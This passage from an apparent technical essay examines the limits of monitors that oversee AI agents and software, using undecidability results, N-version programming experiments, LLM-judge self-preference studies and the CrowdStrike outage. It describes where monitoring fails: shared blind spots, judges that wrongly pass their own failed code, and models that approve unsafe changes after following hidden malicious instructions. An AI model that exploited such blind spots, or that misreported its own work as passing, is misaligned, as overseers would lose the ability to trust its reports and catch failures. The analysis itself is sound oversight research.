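Waiting doesn't help if the text itself is harmful. When an agent emails a script to a customer, the monitor has to classify the script before the email leaves, which is the same undecidable problem the filter has. Another monitor on the customer's computer can stop the deletion there, but few operators control their customers' computers.

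Many rules for language models are too vague for either theorem to apply. "Give no harmful advice" doesn't define a set of texts until someone specifies which texts count as harmful. Amer and colleagues prove that it is undecidable which messages would lead a reader to a harmful action, but only for an imaginary reader who carries out any encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They stress that this is not a theorem about persuading people. An operator could define "harmful" as whatever a particular classifier flags, which makes the rule decidable and easy to enforce exactly. However, the classifier's definition may not match what the operator meant, and no theorem about computation can settle whether it does.

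### Bounded outputs, average error and attackers

Real models stop at a maximum length, so they can't produce every finite text. This leaves only finitely many forbidden outputs, and every finite set is decidable, so an exact filter exists, even if only as a table of answers. With 50,000 possible tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens, the table would need about 10<sup>4,699</sup> entries. A much shorter filter may exist for a particular rule and limit, but if the rule is undecidable, no general method can produce the exact filter for every limit. Such a method would decide the original rule, because one could check any text by setting the limit to its length and running the resulting filter.

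Limits on the programs help more. A filter can decide whether a program deletes a file within its first million steps by running it that far in a sealed test environment. Like a deadline for answering requests, this rule is weaker than the original, and a program that deletes the file after that point will pass.

The theorems also set no minimum on average error, because infinitely many errors can all fall on texts that the model almost never produces. Amer and colleagues point out that, for any pattern of use, some finite set of texts accounts for as large a share of the outputs as one likes, say 99.9 per cent. A filter that releases only the permitted texts in this set never releases a forbidden text, and blocks a permitted one less than 0.1 per cent of the time. But somebody has to sort the set correctly into permitted and forbidden texts, and for an undecidable rule no single algorithm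 can do this for every finite set.

A low average error also gives little protection against people who search for the filter's mistakes. If a share α of uses are attacks, a share σ of attacks obtain a forbidden output and each success costs at least λ, the expected loss per use is at least ασλ. For example, if one use in 1,000 is an attack, 5 per cent of attacks succeed and each success costs $10,000, the expected loss is at least 50 cents per use, or $500,000 over a million uses, even if the filter makes almost no errors for ordinary users. The same bound applies to decidable rules if the filter does not enforce them exactly, so an operator has to measure σ by having people try to break the filter.

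## Shared faults and faults that the monitor adds

A *shared fault* is a single cause that makes the host fail and the monitor miss the failure. For example, if the host's programmers and the monitor's programmers misread the same sentence of a specification, the host does the wrong thing and the monitor approves it. An attacker who searches for a filter's mistakes also makes the host's failures coincide with the monitor's misses, but deliberately.

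### How many failures go unseen

Suppose a host fails in one run out of 100, and its monitor misses one failure in 100. If the misses have nothing to do with what made the host fail, one run in 10,000 fails unseen. Now suppose that 30 per cent of the host's failures also blind the monitor, which still misses 1 per cent of the rest. The share of runs that fail unseen is

0.01 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.01) = 0.00307,

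or about 31 in 10,000. Improving the monitor's performance on the other failures hardly helps. Even if it caught every one of them, 30 runs in 10,000 would still fail unseen.

The important measure is the probability that the monitor misses a failure, given that this particular host has failed. The monitor's overall accuracy may not reflect that probability. A test on planted errors may not reflect it either, because whoever plants them may leave out the errors that the host and monitor have in common.

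### Twenty-seven programs for one task

*N-version programming*, which takes a vote among separately written versions of a program, should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using the same missile-interception task as the 1990 self-check experiment. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it ran on a million more. A program failed a test if it crashed or any of its 241 results differed from a reference program's.

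The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed about 700 of the million tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs failed independently, and eight failed together on two of those tests.

To decide whether three points lie on a line, a program can compute the angle at one of them and check whether it is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot to check for 180 degrees. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. Every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities, so a shared teacher can't explain these faults. Knight and Leveson also don't blame the specification, which others had already debugged in an earlier experiment.

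Voting still reduced the average failure rate, from about 700 per million for single programs to about 40 per million for groups of three. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the average for groups of three would have been about 1 per million.

The result angered some proponents of the method, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and his former students. Knight and Leveson quote and answer them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics called the programming casual, the task small and the testing inadequate, and conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In UCLA's own experiment, which used six programs in six languages, the team found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 it removed before acceptance.

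Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults doesn't measure whether programs fail together, because quite different faults can cause failures on the same input. UCLA had published no test of independence. They also objected that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. Their best evidence is a NASA-led study of 20 programs that used methods close to UCLA's, but tested for independence and rejected it too.

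The two sides disagreed less than their tone suggested. Knight and Leveson claimed only that failures were not independent for their task, not that voting was useless. They objected to safety calculations that multiply small probabilities as if failures were independent. In US civil aviation, a critical system may fail at most about once in a billion hours, or 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level.

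A monitor that someone writes from the host's specification is in much the same position as a second version of the program.

### The same experiment with AI programmers

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Its 69 programs came from combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of them passed the 200 acceptance tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with 115 expected.

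The task requires checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many of the agents wrote programs that computed the circle passing through all three points instead. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all of them has a radius of 13. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. It worked best against failures that occurred in only one program. The worst single program failed 10,469 tests, while no group failed more than 419. But when two programs in a group make the same mistake, they outvote the correct one.

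Changing the model reduces shared faults more than changing the prompt. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44 per cent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, the figure was 24 per cent. Varying the prompts made almost no difference. The programs also failed together more often on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, where an operator would most want a second check.

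Using better models may not prevent a monitor from sharing faults with the system it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models with the same developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities grow.

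### Models that judge their own work

When a host model judges its own output, the monitor has the same blind spots as the host because they are the same model. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured the effect on programming problems, where running the code shows whether it passes a test. They counted how often a judge marked a failed test as passed, then divided the judge's rate for its own programs by its average rate for programs from unrelated models.

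| Judge | Verdicts that were right | Wrongly passed its own failures, compared with others' |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20 times as often |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91% | 6 times |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 1.3 times |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | About equally often |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge of the twelve and had by far the highest ratio. An operator who chose a judge by accuracy alone would pick GPT-5, and might then use it to check itself. The ratio probably combines favouritism with misunderstanding, and both cause the same trouble for the operator. A model that misreads a problem will write the wrong program and then miss the error when it judges that program.

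The bias was weaker on another benchmark, which checks simple instructions such as "no commas". The ratio was above 1 for eleven of the twelve judges, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. A vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

A model's judgment of its own output also depends on whether it sees that output in a fresh context. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate program changes either in a fresh context or later in the conversation in which they had written them. In a fresh context, the ratings separated correct from incorrect changes almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.92 when the rating came one turn after the change and 0.89 when it came in the same turn. In one setting, models that had followed malicious instructions hidden in the code were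 five times as likely to approve the unsafe result if they judged it as their own earlier work. Longer reasoning didn't consistently help.

When a model judged another model's changes in the same conversational format, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. So a developer who tests a self-monitor on a fixed set of examples from other sources will overestimate how well it works.

A fresh context is easy to provide, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, documents and scripts. Review in a fresh session scored 28.6 per cent on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, while a repeated review in the original session scored 21.7 per cent. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1 per cent, and the fresh session's small lead over that could be due to chance. Because the errors were planted, the trial didn't test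 how well a model finds mistakes it would make itself.

Hiding who wrote the output does not reliably remove self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model that judged medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, although the answers were anonymous. Showing the names made the bias about 8 per cent smaller. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite on a task where writing style and answer quality couldn't interfere. Self-preference disappeared under blind judging, but the labels "self" and "other" alone raised and lowered the scores. Khullar and colleagues found that such labels had little effect. The tasks differ too much to say which result would hold for a given monitor.

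Using a different model as the judge removes the bias towards the judge's own work, but not the preferences that models share. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between descriptions written by people and by models. The models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than their general preferences predicted, a difference that could be chance. But all five preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to the human ones, choosing them 77 to 95 per cent of the time, while human judges chose them 36 per cent of the time. A second model would therefore have approved most of the descriptions that the first one preferred.

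Using a different kind of model as the judge may not prevent shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, which are built specifically for this kind of judgment, and finds that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 a monitor crashed Windows computers around the world. The security company CrowdStrike sells a sensor called Falcon, which watches a computer for signs of an attack. The sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and downloads new detection rules without a change to its own code. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage to a miscount:

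1. In February 2024 the company added a type of rule for attacks that abuse communication between programs. Its definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.
2. For months this did no harm. Every rule of this type, including those in the tests, accepted any value in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to look there.
3. On 19 July an update included a rule that required a particular value in the 21st field.
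4. The sensor tried to read the missing value and reached past the end of its list, into memory it had no right to use. In the kernel, such an error stops the whole machine.

CrowdStrike used a program to check new rules against the definition with 21 fields before release. The rule and its check therefore relied on the same wrong number, a shared fault in the process that supplied the monitor's rules. The sensor also lacked the usual test for whether a list is long enough before reading from it, and the company had not released the rules in stages. By 29 July, about 99 per cent of the sensors were online again.

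The company has since added the tests for every field and the staged releases that were missing, and it lets customers decide when to accept new rules.

The sensor could do so much damage because it ran in the kernel. It ran there so that it could observe every new process and file change, block a malicious program before it started, and load early enough to catch malware that runs before ordinary software. In June 2025 Microsoft announced a private preview of a Windows platform that lets security products run outside the kernel. If a monitor outside the kernel crashes, Windows can keep running, though without protection until the monitor restarts. CrowdStrike wrote in 2024 that Windows still needed significant work before a robust security product could work without any kernel driver. Microsoft also requires its security partners to test their updates and release them gradually.

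### Delay, data and opposed corrections

A monitor can cause harm even when it works as designed. If a judge takes two seconds to check each of an agent's 200 tool calls, the task takes almost seven minutes longer.

Delay can also make a correct verdict wrong. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) describes a travel agent program that reads a trip date of 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a reservation. Meanwhile the user moves the trip to 21 June, and the program books the old date. A monitor that compares the booking with the 14 June date will approve it, and the longer the monitor takes, the more likely such a change is.

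The system could lock the date until the booking is complete, or check it again just before completing the booking and redo the work if the date has changed. In Khan's trials with language-model agents, locking used up to 1.6 times as many tokens with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times as many with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Rechecking added about 8 per cent on one workload.

A monitor also needs data that someone has to protect. To search outgoing reports for secrets, it must read the secrets. If it stores its traces, it creates a second copy of that data, and if the judge is a model hosted by another company, that company receives the data too. A monitor attached to ten hosts may hold data from all ten, which makes it a more attractive target for attackers than any one of them. The adapter can withhold fields that the monitor doesn't need, but if the operator withholds too much, the monitor again can't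 tell incident A from incident B.

Two monitors can undo each other's changes. Suppose one monitor adds a server whenever the average load exceeds 65 per cent, to keep responses fast, and another removes a server whenever the load falls below 50 per cent, to save money. With two servers at 70 per cent, the first monitor adds a third. The load falls to 47 per cent, so the second monitor removes a server, which brings the load back to 70 per cent. The cycle then repeats, even though both monitors are following their rules correctly.

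To prevent the cycle, the second monitor should act only below 43 per cent, because going from two servers to three cuts the load by a third, from 65 per cent at the threshold to 43. But someone has to notice that the two rules interact, and the developers of two reusable monitors may never have heard of each other. A common policy that ranks the monitors' requests would also prevent the cycle, but it requires deciding in advance whether speed or cost matters more.

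Two monitors can also interfere with each other even when their goals are compatible. If both read a list of blocked addresses, each adds one, and each writes the whole list back, the later write erases the earlier addition. Khan reproduced this kind of silent loss in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance. Locking prevents it but doesn't resolve conflicts between monitors with opposing goals.

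### Who monitors the monitor?

Monitors fail too, and a second monitor added to catch those failures would need a monitor of its own. This regress is limited in practice because each extra monitor soon adds too little to be worthwhile. In the opening example, 31 runs in 10,000 failed unseen. A second monitor that independently misses 1 per cent of ordinary failures, but is blind to the same 30 per cent as the first, would reduce that number only to 30. If it could detect half of the failures that the first is blind to, the number would fall to about 15. A monitor with different blind spots can therefore help a great deal, even when another copy of the existing design would be nearly useless.

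Engineers usually try to end the regress in one of four ways.

One remedy is to make the monitor much simpler than its host, as in designs where a simple verified controller stands by to take over. Liu and colleagues defend LivePlan's fixed rules on these grounds. They argue that a language model that both judges and advises tends to find problems because it is instructed to look for them. In their example, an advisor sent an agent looking for a nonexistent file, which made it fail a task it had previously solved. Fixed rules can't invent a file, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the rules can be incomplete, and users have to add the missing ones. The benefit is also limited to the parts that are kept simple, and even simple code can fail. CrowdStrike's crash came from a basic error in a count of fields.

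Another approach is to prove the monitor's code correct. Khan did this for programs that detect four kinds of conflict between agents sharing data. A proof checker confirmed that the detectors report every conflict that fits the formal definitions and nothing else. The proofs still rely on two assumptions about how the program represents data, and on the computer's locks working as documented. They don't cover processors that reorder memory operations or threads that crash while holding a lock, and they don't guarantee that the system keeps making progress. The model also assumes that an agent given the same input always produces the same output. One of the proofs about prevention holds only if every operation writes something. On a workload where some operations only read, Khan measured a 3 per cent rate of outdated decisions that went through unnoticed. A proof shows only that the code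 matches a definition, so the monitor will still miss any kind of failure that the definition leaves out.

Isolation puts the monitor in a separate process or on a separate machine, so that the monitor and its host can't crash or alter each other. A fresh context does something similar for a model that reviews its own work. Isolation stops damage from spreading, but it doesn't stop two separate components from making the same mistake. Ariane 5's two guidance units were physically separate, yet both made the same mistake and shut down within a tenth of a second of each other. An isolated monitor may also observe less, which is why security companies wanted their software to run in the kernel.

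Of the four, only diversity addresses shared faults directly, and it works only partially. The experiments with programs and judges suggest that different models are better than copies of one model but still far from independent. Choosing the models carefully helps. On the measure used by Nogueira and colleagues, where 0 means independence, the tested pair with the least overlap in failures scored 0.80 and the most similar pair of weak models scored 2.40. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers look for common failure modes and change the design to remove them. For an agent, that could mean a monitor that uses different evidence, such as a bank's record of a payment instead of the agent's account of it.

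Agreement between diverse monitors is weaker evidence than it seems because, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, errors that are shared and internally consistent leave no contradiction to find. The four replies also don't settle what happens as the host changes. A host that learns may start to behave in ways that a fixed monitor does not detect.

An operator can estimate the overlap by collecting host failures that were found without the monitor's help, such as through customer complaints, and counting how many the monitor missed. If the monitor caught all of 100 such failures, its true miss rate could still be almost 3 per cent, and a host that fails once in 100 runs needs about 10,000 runs to produce that many. The count leaves out failures that nobody noticed, so the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.
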